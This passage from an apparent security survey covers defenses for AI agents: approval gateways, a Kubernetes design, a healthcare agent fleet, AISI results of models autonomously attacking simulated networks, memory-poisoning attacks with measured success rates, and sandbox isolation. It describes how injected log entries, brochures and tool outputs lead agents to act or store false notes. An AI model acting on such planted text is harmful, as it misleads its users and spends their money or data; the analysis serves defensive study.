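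But the approver also sees a reason for the request, which a compromised agent may have written. People who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Podala Narasimha tries to keep the number of approvals down by having agents propose changes that a person can review and later reverse. Nobody has measured how many approvals his design would require.

His design also lets agents read data without approval, even in production. That keeps agents useful, but an attacker can do a lot of damage with read access alone. The attacker in the Sysdig case read a key, a password and a database, and Clark reports no changes to any of them. Podala Narasimha keeps stored secrets out of the agents' reach and removes personal data from logs. An operator should go further and treat a large export of private records as irreversible, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

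### A Kubernetes design and a healthcare fleet

Two published designs combine most of these controls. Podala Narasimha's, from October 2026, is a reference architecture, a general plan for others to adapt. He wrote example policies and worked out how to set it up on the Kubernetes services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

In his main example, an alert reports errors in an online shop's checkout. A planning agent asks a separate reading agent to summarize the logs, then proposes restarting the checkout service. The gateway holds the request until an engineer approves it. A tool server then makes the change with a token that carries the requester's authority, and the API server checks the request again.

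Podala Narasimha traced four scenarios on paper and judged for himself which controls address each of ten threats, but he measured neither security nor cost. He also proposes experiments, including one that would switch off the upper layers to see whether each lower layer can stop an attack alone.

The example policies show why that experiment is needed. In one scenario, a hostile log entry contains an instruction to shut down the checkout service, and Podala Narasimha says the attack would have to defeat three independent barriers. The last is a rule at the API server, which, as printed, covers only requests from accounts in the agents' section of the cluster. In his architecture, the tool servers send their requests to the API server from accounts in another section, so the rule would not apply to them. It would still apply to an agent that somehow reached the API server with its own token.

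The fix is short, and he does write in his list of components that such rules should also cover tool identities. But an operator who copied the example would have one fewer barrier than the paper describes and might not find out until an attack.

*Caging the Agents* (March 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents in production at a healthcare technology company. According to the abstract, the company implemented four layers of defense: sandboxes with their own kernel-like layer, secret brokers, egress allowlists and rules about untrusted text. But the paper later calls the Kubernetes setup that contains the first three a "migration target", and the agents were still running on virtual machines.

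The company had built more modest defenses. It went through three versions of the virtual machine's image between February 3 and March 9, adding a firewall, tighter file permissions, automatic updates, logs of outgoing traffic and DNS filtering. It gave all nine agents written rules against following injected instructions. It also set up another OpenClaw agent to audit the fleet.

The March 11 audit, which supplied the main measurements, found four serious problems on three machines, including 12 credentials in one agent's shell startup file, and two configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The company fixed all four that day. The other six of the nine machines had only low-severity findings, but less serious problems with stored credentials remained open on two of the three.

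This is useful evidence that credentials end up in unsafe places even while a team is working on security. The paper reports no attacks on the fleet, so it offers little evidence about containing an attacker. Its claim to cover nine of 11 known attack patterns comes from matching each pattern to a planned or existing control. The paper also describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated steps span only 36 days.

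The fleet's audit agent poses the same problem as a secret store. It can log in to all nine machines, so an attacker who hijacked it could reach them all. The company limited the agent's cloud permissions and kept the logs of its actions where the agent couldn't alter them. Those logs would help investigators afterwards but wouldn't stop the attacker from logging in.

The paper acknowledges this and suggests using scanners that aren't agents, or using one system to find problems and another to fix them. An ordinary scanner seems the better choice. Searching files for keys and checking permissions doesn't require a language model, and a program that doesn't follow instructions in the files it scans isn't open to prompt injection.

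### How far AI attackers get in AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests how well AI models can move through a network without human help. Its simulation *The Last Ones* models a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, including credential theft and lateral movement, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

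In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports. A newer version of the same model finished six of ten in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The conditions favored the attacker. The models started with access to the network, AISI had built in a route to the goal, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

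On December 1, AISI published results from a harder simulation, *Zero Energy*, which has no planted route. Its Windows accounts are split among three separately managed domains, for the company's offices, administration and research. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and the network has automatic protection software and a dedicated machine for administrators. The models had to gain control of the research systems, starting with no login credentials.

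| Results published | Simulation | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | *The Last Ones* | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | *The Last Ones* | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | *The Last Ones* | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | *Zero Energy* | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | *Zero Energy* | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that an infrastructure fault cut short |
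| December 2026 | *Zero Energy* | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for the two Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol had posted the best result on *The Last Ones* in July, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Its failure was therefore probably due to the stronger controls, though they didn't hold back its successors.

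The network's segmentation did not work as AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore limited evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. The models still had to obtain every credential themselves, which makes the result more useful as evidence of what an attacker can do after segmentation fails.

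OpenAI's usual safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials were off, and no security team was watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. He also notes that many real networks may be less secure than this one.

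These models had hacking tools and an explicit order to attack. A hijacked invoice agent usually has neither, and its model may refuse to attack. The results are therefore a better guide to what an attacker's own agent could do with access gained through a hijacked agent than to what the hijacked agent would do itself. They also suggest the attempt would be cheap. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 for a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run.

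The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team a fair chance to notice and cut off access. The attacker in the Sysdig case needed less than six minutes once the stolen credential was in use. Few teams could respond in that time, so the secret store would have had to refuse the first request automatically.

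## Memory injection

Persistent memory is text or records that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. Memory injection, which many papers call memory poisoning, means causing an agent to store content that later misleads or directs it. An attacker may be able to do this even if they can't reach another system.

Suppose the housing charity's bookkeeper asks the agent to summarize a brochure from a stationery firm, Larch Paper. The brochure wrongly calls Larch the charity's preferred supplier, and the agent saves this as a fact about the charity. Two months later the bookkeeper asks for more paper, and the agent orders it from Larch. This scenario is plausible. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft report from February 2026 on the manipulation of AI memory for profit.

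Three other attacks look similar:

| Attack | What it changes | How the content gets there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in one session | The model's current context | The agent reads it during a task | Ending the session |
| Memory injection | The agent's own notes | The agent writes it | Deleting the note and anything derived from it |
| Poisoned document collection | Documents the agent searches | Somebody else loads them | Deleting the documents |
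| Poisoned training data | The model itself | The developer trains on it | Retraining or replacing the model |

Memory injection can begin with a prompt injection, but it doesn't have to. Larch's brochure, for example, gave the agent no instructions. A stored prompt injection may also have little effect. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested a standard prompt injection on agents with memory. The agents stored it about as often as they stored text designed for memory injection, but acted on it in later sessions at most 16.7% of the time. They seldom retrieved it because it didn't resemble the later requests.

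An agent's memory is similar to a document collection in that the agent looks up text in both, but the agent also decides what goes into its memory. That step gives the operator an extra chance to stop an attack. It can also help the attacker, because an agent that rewrites hostile text in its own words may lose track of where the text came from.

### Why file permissions and integrity checks miss it

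File permissions can keep other accounts out of the agent's memory files, but the agent's own account must have write access. If the agent saves a false note about a supplier, permissions don't block it, because an authorized account is changing the expected file through the normal function.

An integrity check compares a file with a fingerprint of an approved version. This works well for programs and for the files that define an agent's identity, because those should rarely change, but a memory file may change every day. If the operator takes a new fingerprint after each write, the check will protect any false note along with the true ones. Signing each entry has the same weakness, since the signature proves only that the agent wrote it.

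These controls stop another user or program from editing the memory directly. Torres and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the memory from outside, and their attacks still work. Making the memory read-only would stop these attacks, but then the agent couldn't learn anything new.

An agent can write to memory for several ordinary reasons. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four:

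- Something the agent reads tells it to save a piece of information.
- Its standing instructions tell it to keep anything useful.
- A conversation has grown too long, so the agent condenses it into notes.
- The agent turns a finished task into a procedure it can reuse.

The note about Larch probably came from the standing instructions. A false procedure could be worse than a false fact, because the agent follows the procedure's steps directly. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and can build later steps around a hostile one.

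### From writing to effect

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, published in November 2026, includes a simple formal model of memory. After session t, the memory is

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here τₜ is the record of the session, which includes the request, the agent's tool calls, the tool outputs and the final answer. U is the write operation. Depending on the system, it may extract facts, write a summary or merge new information into old notes.

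Before the agent starts on a request, the memory system looks for relevant notes:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

For a new request xₜ, the retrieval operation ρ returns cₜ, and the agent receives both xₜ and cₜ. Retrieval uses the memory as the previous session left it, so anything the agent reads in one session can affect it through memory in any later session.

In the charity's case, the brochure enters τ₁ when the agent reads it. The attacker controls only the brochure's text and has no access to U, ρ or the bookkeeper's requests. At the end of the session, U may save the false preference or drop it as advertising.

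Session 2 is about overdue rent. The memory system updates its notes again, M₂ = U(M₁, τ₂). This update could delete or overwrite the preference, but suppose it doesn't.

In session 3 the bookkeeper asks for more paper. The system computes c₃ = ρ(M₂, x₃), and the note about Larch probably ranks high because it mentions paper. But if the memory holds ten genuine notes about paper orders and the system retrieves only three notes, the false note may not be among them.

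Finally, the agent has to act on the note. It could also check the supplier register first, or ask the bookkeeper.

The attack fails if any stage fails. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of saving the note, the note has a 90% chance of surviving, the system then has a 50% chance of retrieving it, and the agent has a 40% chance of acting on it. The chance that this particular order goes to Larch is

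0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 16%

The bookkeeper will order paper again, however, and a note that survives gets another chance each time.

In the model, the agent writes to memory once, after each session, whereas OpenClaw can also save notes during a session. This changes the timing, but the attack still has to succeed at every stage.

### AgentPoison, MINJA and a fuller memory

Early attacks assumed that the attacker could write to an agent's memory directly, which file permissions are meant to prevent. One of them, AgentPoison (2024), planted examples in memory that the agent would retrieve when a request contained a chosen trigger. The AgentPoison paper reported high success with very few planted examples, according to *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026).

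MINJA, from 2025, dropped that assumption. Its attacker is an ordinary user who only sends queries and gradually leads the agent to save false records itself. MINJA reports that over 95% of attempts saved a false record to memory, and that over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. The victim is a different user, so the attack requires a memory that several people share.

Those tests mostly started with little in memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker tried to make the agent return one patient's data when somebody asked about another. Sunil and colleagues used 50 versions of the attack and varied what was already in memory and how many memories the agent retrieved for each request.

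| Memories before the attack | Memories retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six, two of them about the victim | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Same six | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Same six | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Most attacks failed when the agent had six genuine memories and retrieved only three memories. Retrieving more brought the false memories back into the context. The tests that retrieved five and ten memories used four attacker messages. When the agent retrieved three, doubling the attacker's messages from two to four made little difference.

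Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital with millions of records. They may be right, but they tested only one pair of patients. Their agent also measured similarity by counting the characters that differ between two texts, which favored genuine notes about the same patient. Many newer systems compare meanings instead, so an attacker can try to write a note that closely matches the expected request.

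### Success rates in later studies

Researchers then tested attackers who never talk to the agent and can only put text where it will read it.

| Study | Agents and memory | What the attacker supplied | Stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, June | OpenClaw and Hermes, one model | Text in pages, emails, files and other sources | 34.25% on OpenClaw, 66.67% on Hermes | 17.40% and 64.70% of stored entries |
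| Torres and colleagues, July | Five memory systems, four models | An email or calendar invitation aimed at a likely later request | About 98% | About 60% |
| Karunanidhi, August | Aegis, his own memory product | Plain false statements | The filter refused none of 360 | Accuracy fell from 85% to 30% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Five memory systems, GPT-5.6 Luna | One passage in a tool's output | 61% to 99% | 8% to 21% of later tasks |

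These rates measure different things, so readers can't use the table to rank the attacks. Torres and colleagues sent the agent a request chosen to match the stored text. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many for which the stored text was irrelevant. Dash and colleagues' "attack success rate" covers only the write to memory. *InjecMEM* (2026), which attacks the memory systems MemoryOS and MemGPT (now called Letta), uses clearer measures: how often the agent retrieves the injected text, how often the attack works after retrieval, and how often both happen.

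Torres and colleagues' tests were realistic in other ways too. The attackers knew at most what a colleague or business partner might know, and the agents' memories already held a simulated working week of emails, meetings and changed deadlines. ExpeL, which stores past action plans as examples rather than facts, was the hardest to mislead, but its agents still acted on the injected content 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

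Yang and colleagues provide the most detail about where attacks fail. These are their results for a simple attack, before they optimized it:

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved on later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on across all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% |
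| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% |

The last column is the product of the two before it (for Graphiti, 0.3343 × 0.2321 ≈ 7.76%). Graphiti stored the hostile text nearly every time, but it retrieves short facts about how things are related rather than whole records, and those facts often left the hostile part out. Mem0 stored less of the hostile text, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts from each session.

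Yang and colleagues then had another model repeatedly rewrite the attack for each memory system. With Letta, the share of retrievals that the agent acted on rose from 23.59% to 64.06%, and the overall rate reached 46.26%. Graphiti's overall rate rose only to 9.31%. A memory system's design therefore seems to matter a lot, although no system resisted the attack completely.

Injected text could also spread. When an agent acted on a stored instruction, the memory system sometimes saved a record of the action, which created another hostile memory. Deleting the original instruction may then leave copies behind.

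In another test, the agents' memories held about 50 earlier conversations before the attack. The agents then acted on the injected text in at most 5.32% of later tasks, the rate with Memora, and never did so with Letta. This supports Sunil and colleagues' finding that genuine memories crowd out false ones. But the attack still worked at least once in 45.16% of runs with Memora, because each run gave it many chances.

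### Why a better memory is easier to attack

An agent that saves only what its operator explicitly asks it to remember would avoid saving most false notes, but it would also forget the deadline in yesterday's email. An agent that saves freely would remember the deadline, but it is also more likely to save Larch's claim.

Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that writes to memory more freely. Hermes condenses its notes after 2,200 characters, so an attacker can easily trigger a write. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false note reaches the agent even if it is unrelated to the user's request. In these tests, OpenClaw retrieved notes only when the agent searched for them.

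Multiplying the storage and effect rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The OpenClaw rate could be higher for a note that reaches the main memory file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of each session.

The two agents differed most on plausible false facts that contained no instructions. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of these and Hermes stored 64.50%. Dash and colleagues ran both agents on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference came from the agents' software and prompts. They didn't measure how much more useful Hermes' memory was, though that benefit is supposed to justify the extra risk.

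Retrieval involves the same compromise. An agent that retrieves ten notes is more likely to find the one it needs than an agent that retrieves three, but in Sunil and colleagues' tests it was also more likely to retrieve a note the attacker had planted.

### Filters at the moment of writing

The simplest defense is a filter that checks each note before the agent stores it. Many of these filters look for signs of prompt injection, such as a command for the model to ignore its instructions.

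Karunanidhi tested a four-stage filter against false statements that contained no instructions. One was that the user had 15 playlists on a music service, when the real number was 20. He wrote three false conversations for each of 120 questions, and these 360 conversations made up 1.2% of the memory. The filter rejected none of them, though it had caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test. The agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

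He argues that a better filter of this kind wouldn't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the false number from the true one. To detect the error, the filter would already need to have the correct number. The argument is convincing for facts the filter cannot check. But the charity could check a claim about a preferred supplier against its register, which would require access to the register rather than a better reading of the brochure.

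Detection also depends heavily on how an attack is worded. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of attacks that used commanding language but only 6% of those written as polite requests or false facts. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on their own attacks. The best one caught 67.67% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 42.50% of those without obvious warning signs. Another detector wrongly flagged over half of the harmless examples. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors to memory injection brought modest gains at best.

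Torres and colleagues built a filter that scores each note instead of looking for known attacks. In its strictest version, a language model rates seven properties from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer or more useful. Ordinary code rejects the note if the rating for potential harm is below 0.6. Otherwise it computes

F = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

C is the average of the ratings for sensitivity and source, and N is the average of those for contradiction, instructions, verifiability and future use. The code rejects the note if F is below 0.4, and a second model then checks whether an attacker has manipulated the first model.

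The note about Larch might score 0 for its source and 1 for sensitivity, so C = 0.5. If it scores 0 for verifiability and 1 for the other three properties, N = 0.75 and F = 0.6. The note then passes comfortably despite its untrusted source, unless the language model rates it as potentially harmful. The lowest harm rating is for content that "could change agent behavior", but a genuine supplier preference should do that too.

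The strict filter still reduced the share of attacks reaching memory to 15% on average with three of the four models. With Llama, the weakest model, 77% got through. Adding a second check when the agent retrieved notes brought overall attack success below 12% on average, and to 20% with Llama. On A-MEM, the study's main example, one measure of answer quality fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale for most models. Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the filter and tried to get around it.

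### Notes that are harmless alone

A filter that judges one note at a time can also miss notes that are acceptable individually but mislead the agent together. Suppose a newsletter leads the agent to record that the charity buys paper from whichever firm won its last comparison. A later email leads it to record that the comparison took place in March, and a leaflet leads it to record that Larch won in March. None of these notes contains an instruction. When the bookkeeper asks for paper, the agent retrieves all three and concludes that it should order from Larch.

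A note can also do nothing until a particular situation arises. If it affects only the December stationery order, a filter that tests the agent's behavior on ordinary requests will detect no change.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested 1,227 cases of direct, combined and triggered attacks on ten models. They measured how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. This is a selection from the twelve defenses they tried:

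| Defense | Direct | Combined | Triggered | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Language model judges each write | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| Several defenses together | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

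The consistency check stopped about nine in ten of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, nearly two thirds of the triggered ones, and a little over half of the combined ones.

Ranking by source reliability did almost nothing against direct attacks but worked well against combined ones. A combined attack usually works only if the agent retrieves all its pieces, so the defense can block it by removing just one. Even without a defense, combined attacks were less effective because the agent often failed to retrieve every piece.

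Gao and colleagues describe combined and triggered attacks as a structural blind spot for filters that check memory writes. This seems right for combined attacks, at least when the filter doesn't have access to related notes, but a bit strong for triggered ones. A rule about December orders is visible in the text when the agent saves it, and a filter could block any standing rule that came from an outsider. In the tests, the model that judged each write did slightly better against triggered attacks than against combined ones.

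More capable models weren't clearly safer. With no defense, attacks succeeded 66.87% of the time on GPT-5 and 54.67% on the older GPT-4o.

### Trust scores and provenance labels

A memory system can give each note a trust score instead of accepting or refusing it outright. The agent then prefers notes with high scores and ignores those below a threshold.

Sunil and colleagues scored each note using a model's assessment and checks for dangerous code and known attack patterns. They also compared answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. Scores fell over time so that old notes gradually lost influence.

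With GPT-4o-mini, the system stored none of the 23 notes it evaluated, which left the agent's memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 notes, including 54 from the attacker, and gave all 82 a perfect score. A retrieval check at the standard threshold would have let all 54 through. A score that depends on a model's confidence is unreliable when an attacker writes text to sound convincing.

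Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what was derived from it. A provenance label avoids the confidence problem because it describes the data's source rather than its content. Aegis, for example, gives notes from the user a higher trust score than notes from web pages, tools or other agents. It ranks notes by a weighted sum of this score and how closely each note matches the request.

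Karunanidhi found that the product's default setting was no better than having no defense. With the default weights, a trusted note could outrank an untrusted one only if the untrusted note's lead in similarity was less than 0.175, but the false notes resembled the questions so closely that their lead was 0.32.

He then increased the weight on trust. An untrusted note now lost 0.245 points, while a perfect match with the request was worth 0.45. To beat a trusted note, an untrusted one needed a similarity lead of

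0.245 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.54

This was more than the attacker had, so the defense worked. When most of the untrusted notes were harmless, it raised accuracy under attack from 31.67% to 70%. But the defense applies the same penalty to genuine notes from untrusted sources. When the notes containing the answers were untrusted, the agent retrieved none of them for any of 120 questions, and its accuracy fell to 4.17%.

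The charity's agent learns most of what it knows from suppliers' invoices and emails, so the higher setting could make its memory nearly useless. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted notes instead of lowering their scores. An agent that retrieves ten notes, for example, could take at most three from outsiders. This looks better for such an agent, but he hasn't built it. Three false notes could still mislead an agent if the trusted notes don't mention the subject.

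Labels also have to survive the agent's own rewriting. An agent may summarize a web page and save the summary as if it were its own observation, which *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls laundering. The paper proposes having a trusted part of the system record each note's true origin and preventing later rewriting from raising the note's authority. Karunanidhi reports that the paper includes a machine-checked proof that some binding of this kind is necessary.

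It can be hard to tell which source a note came from. If the agent reads the bookkeeper's message and a supplier's email in the same session, its summary may draw on both. The safe choice is to give the summary the label of its least trusted source. But an agent that reads outside documents all day would then label nearly everything it learns as untrusted, and the operator would have to let it use some of that material to get useful work from it.

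### Limits on what a memory can authorize

The operator can also assume that some false notes will get through and limit the harm they can do. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a firewall that checks a risky action before the agent carries it out. The check uses the platform's own records of where a memory came from, so rewording the memory doesn't change the result. Content shouldn't gain authority by passing through memory, so a note based on Larch's brochure can't authorize an order two months after the agent read it, because the brochure itself couldn't authorize one.

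The charity's agent could use any note to suggest a supplier, but it would need the bookkeeper's approval or an entry in the register to place an order. It would always take bank details from the register. This would stop the most expensive mistakes even if every filter failed. CaMeL, the design described earlier that separates actions from data, enforces similar policies within a single task.

But this wouldn't protect the agent's answers. If the bookkeeper asks which supplier the charity prefers, the agent can still name Larch without using a tool that requires permission. All of Karunanidhi's attacks were of this kind.

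Separate stores could help with answers as well. The agent might keep one store for what its operator has told it and another for what it has read elsewhere, and consult the second only when a task needs it. Dash and colleagues recommend a related kind of isolation, in which the agent doesn't treat outside content as the user's own words when deciding what to save, but they didn't test it. The separation would also have to apply when the agent writes to memory. If the agent can read a brochure and then write to the operator's store, an attacker can use the brochure to get text into that store.

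A person could also review new notes before the agent relies on them. The bookkeeper would probably notice a false claim about the charity's preferred supplier, especially if the review screen showed that it came from Larch. She'd be much less likely to spot a wrong delivery date among 40 correct ones, since people use an agent's memory partly to avoid remembering such things. None of these studies measured how well people review notes. A sensible compromise would be to review only notes that come from outside sources and concern money, contacts or permissions.

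### What the defenses cost when nobody attacks

Most of what an agent reads isn't hostile, so a defense also has to work when there is no attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defenses on five long conversations containing no attacks, running each test three times. Each test covered 750 turns and 255 questions.

| Defense | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns typical of prompt injection | 0% | Nothing |
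| Provenance check | 0% | Nothing |
| Language model checks each turn before writing | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Language model checks each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% of the memories it judged |
| All four together | 4.5% | What the two model-based checks blocked |

Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, so the number of tokens roughly indicates the running cost. No defense caused a detectable drop in accuracy, though the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

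The provenance check's perfect record means very little, because the check blocked anything that didn't come from the user and the test treated every turn as coming from the user. Karunanidhi's results are a much better guide to how such a check could impair an agent that learns from outside documents.

The check on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. It judged each memory without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from, and in a blind review of 50 decisions to withhold, only two were justified by the memory's content. Accuracy still held up, perhaps because many of the withheld memories were irrelevant to the question. Missing memories might matter more for an agent that places orders, so an operator who uses a check like this should log what it withholds and read some of the entries.

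## Isolation between agents that share one machine

The charity's agent ran on the same machine as a colleague's agent, and an attacker who hijacked one could mislead the other through a folder that both could read. Multi-tenant isolation means keeping each tenant's data and authority separate on shared infrastructure, even when another tenant is hostile or hijacked.

Protecting the host doesn't stop one agent from reading everything another agent saves if both run under the same account.

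An agent can keep a separate transcript for each person who messages it, but its tools still open the same files with the same credentials. OpenClaw gives every conversation a session key, which the gateway uses to load the right transcript. The developers stress that this key only routes messages and doesn't authorize anyone to do anything.

### Who shares the machine

One owner may run several agents, such as a personal assistant, one for the family and one that answers the public. A prompt injection could make one of them attack the others, even if none was hostile at first. Each therefore needs its own credentials, workspace and list of tools. OpenClaw supports this within one gateway. In the examples in its documentation, the personal agent has full access, the family agent can only read files inside a sandbox, and the public agent has no file or shell tools.

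Several people may also share one agent, which is harder to secure because a barrier between processes can't separate people who use the same process. OpenClaw's developers accept this for a company team whose members trust each other, if the agent is used only for business and runs on its own machine or in its own container, with its own operating-system account and browser profile.

If the users don't trust each other, the agent's software has to keep them apart. Pirch and colleagues suggest a separate session cache and tool workspace for each user, and the tools must also check what each user is allowed to do. Current agents are far from this. None of the four agents Pirch and colleagues studied deliberately isolates even the tool calls within a single task, since all the results go into the same model context.

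The most demanding case is a machine that runs agents for mutually hostile owners. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) assume an attacker who has root inside their own environment and can send its kernel any request. This assumption is right here because a customer may run hostile code on purpose, and so may an attacker who hijacks an honest customer's agent. For owners who are hostile to one another, OpenClaw's developers advise separate gateways and credentials, ideally with separate operating-system users or hosts.

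### From separate accounts to separate machines

The simplest barrier is a separate operating-system account for each agent. The kernel then blocks each agent from opening another's private files. The agents still share the kernel, the local network ports, the folder for temporary files and usually the list of running programs. A file with loose permissions breaks the separation, as does any flaw that lets an ordinary account become root. Separate accounts use almost no extra memory and barely slow the machine.

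Containers go further by giving each group of processes its own view of the files, processes and network. The operator can also limit each group's memory and processor time. But all the containers share the host's kernel. An attacker can escape a container through a flaw in that kernel or in the software that starts containers, or through a misconfiguration, such as one that gives the container access to the host's files.

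A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that sits between the container and the real kernel. In gVisor, the best-known example, a component called Sentry imitates a kernel and handles most requests, while another, Gofer, passes file requests to the host. An attacker normally has to defeat gVisor before attacking the host's kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates this isolation as weaker than a virtual machine's because the host still handles some requests. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) reports that gVisor runs fewer programs than Docker, the most widely used container software, because it doesn't support every request a program can make.

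A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides hardware among virtual machines, keeps it separate from the others. Amazon built one called Firecracker for its Lambda service. It provides a network connection and a disk but omits features such as USB and graphics processors, which leaves less for an attacker to exploit (*Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler*, 2026). Kata Containers similarly runs ordinary containers inside small virtual machines.

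As with any virtual machine, an attacker who takes over a microVM's kernel must still get past the hypervisor. But Firecracker and often Kata rely on KVM, a hypervisor built into Linux, so isolation also depends on the host's kernel. Moore and Zenla cite attacks that used this connection to make the host's kernel carry out operations. The agents also share a processor, which can leak information through small differences in timing.

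Agents on separate machines don't share a kernel, hypervisor or processor. Only the network and any common accounts or services still connect them, so a stolen credential becomes the most likely way to get from one agent to another. According to Moore and Zenla, renting a whole physical server from Amazon costs at least $4 an hour, while the smallest virtual one costs less than a cent. Most people who rent "a separate machine" in the cloud therefore get a virtual machine and rely on the provider's hypervisor to keep other customers out.

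### Start-up time, speed and memory

Published start-up times vary so much that they don't even agree on the order:

| Method | Moore and Zenla, measured | Wang and Zheng, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Not tested | 0.006 seconds |
| Docker | 0.57 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| gVisor | 0.68 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 seconds | Not listed |
| Firecracker | 2.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

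The right-hand column comes from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a light sandbox that shares the host's kernel. Firecracker is the fastest of the established systems in one column and the slowest in the other. Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container, and note that Firecracker's developers reported only the time to start the virtual machine. An operator waiting for an agent to start work should expect a wait closer to the longer figure. Both papers involve a commercial interest, since Moore and Zenla work for a company that makes a rival to these systems and Wang's company makes Sandlock.

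Operators can avoid much of the wait by saving a snapshot of a sandbox that has already started and restoring copies of it. *Readie* (2026) reports that restored sandboxes were ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, with the packages already loaded. *SpecBox* (2026) points out that the agent may still have to wait for its tools to connect. Operators must take the snapshot before any customer uses the sandbox, because every copy contains whatever was in memory at the time.

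Once running, the systems differ mainly in how they handle requests to the kernel. In Moore and Zenla's calculation test, gVisor and Kata were as fast as Docker. Firecracker ran at half the speed, probably because its setup used the assigned processors poorly. But a simple web server, which makes many kernel requests, took 220 milliseconds to finish a test under gVisor and 15 under Docker. Compiling a large program took at least one and a half times as long under gVisor or Kata as under Docker. That slowdown would matter for a coding agent that compiles all day, but probably not for one that mostly waits for a model's answers.

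A shared server may run out of memory before it runs out of processing power. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each agent's container used about 50 megabytes of memory when idle and 200 at its peak. A microVM also needs memory for its own kernel. *TideSand* (2026) found that agents' sandboxes use the processor in short bursts but keep their memory between bursts. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested agents in Firecracker microVMs on hosts with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. With the simplest way of running them, only 20% to 70% of attempts were completed because the hosts ran out of memory. Reclaiming memory from microVMs while they waited for the model largely prevented this.

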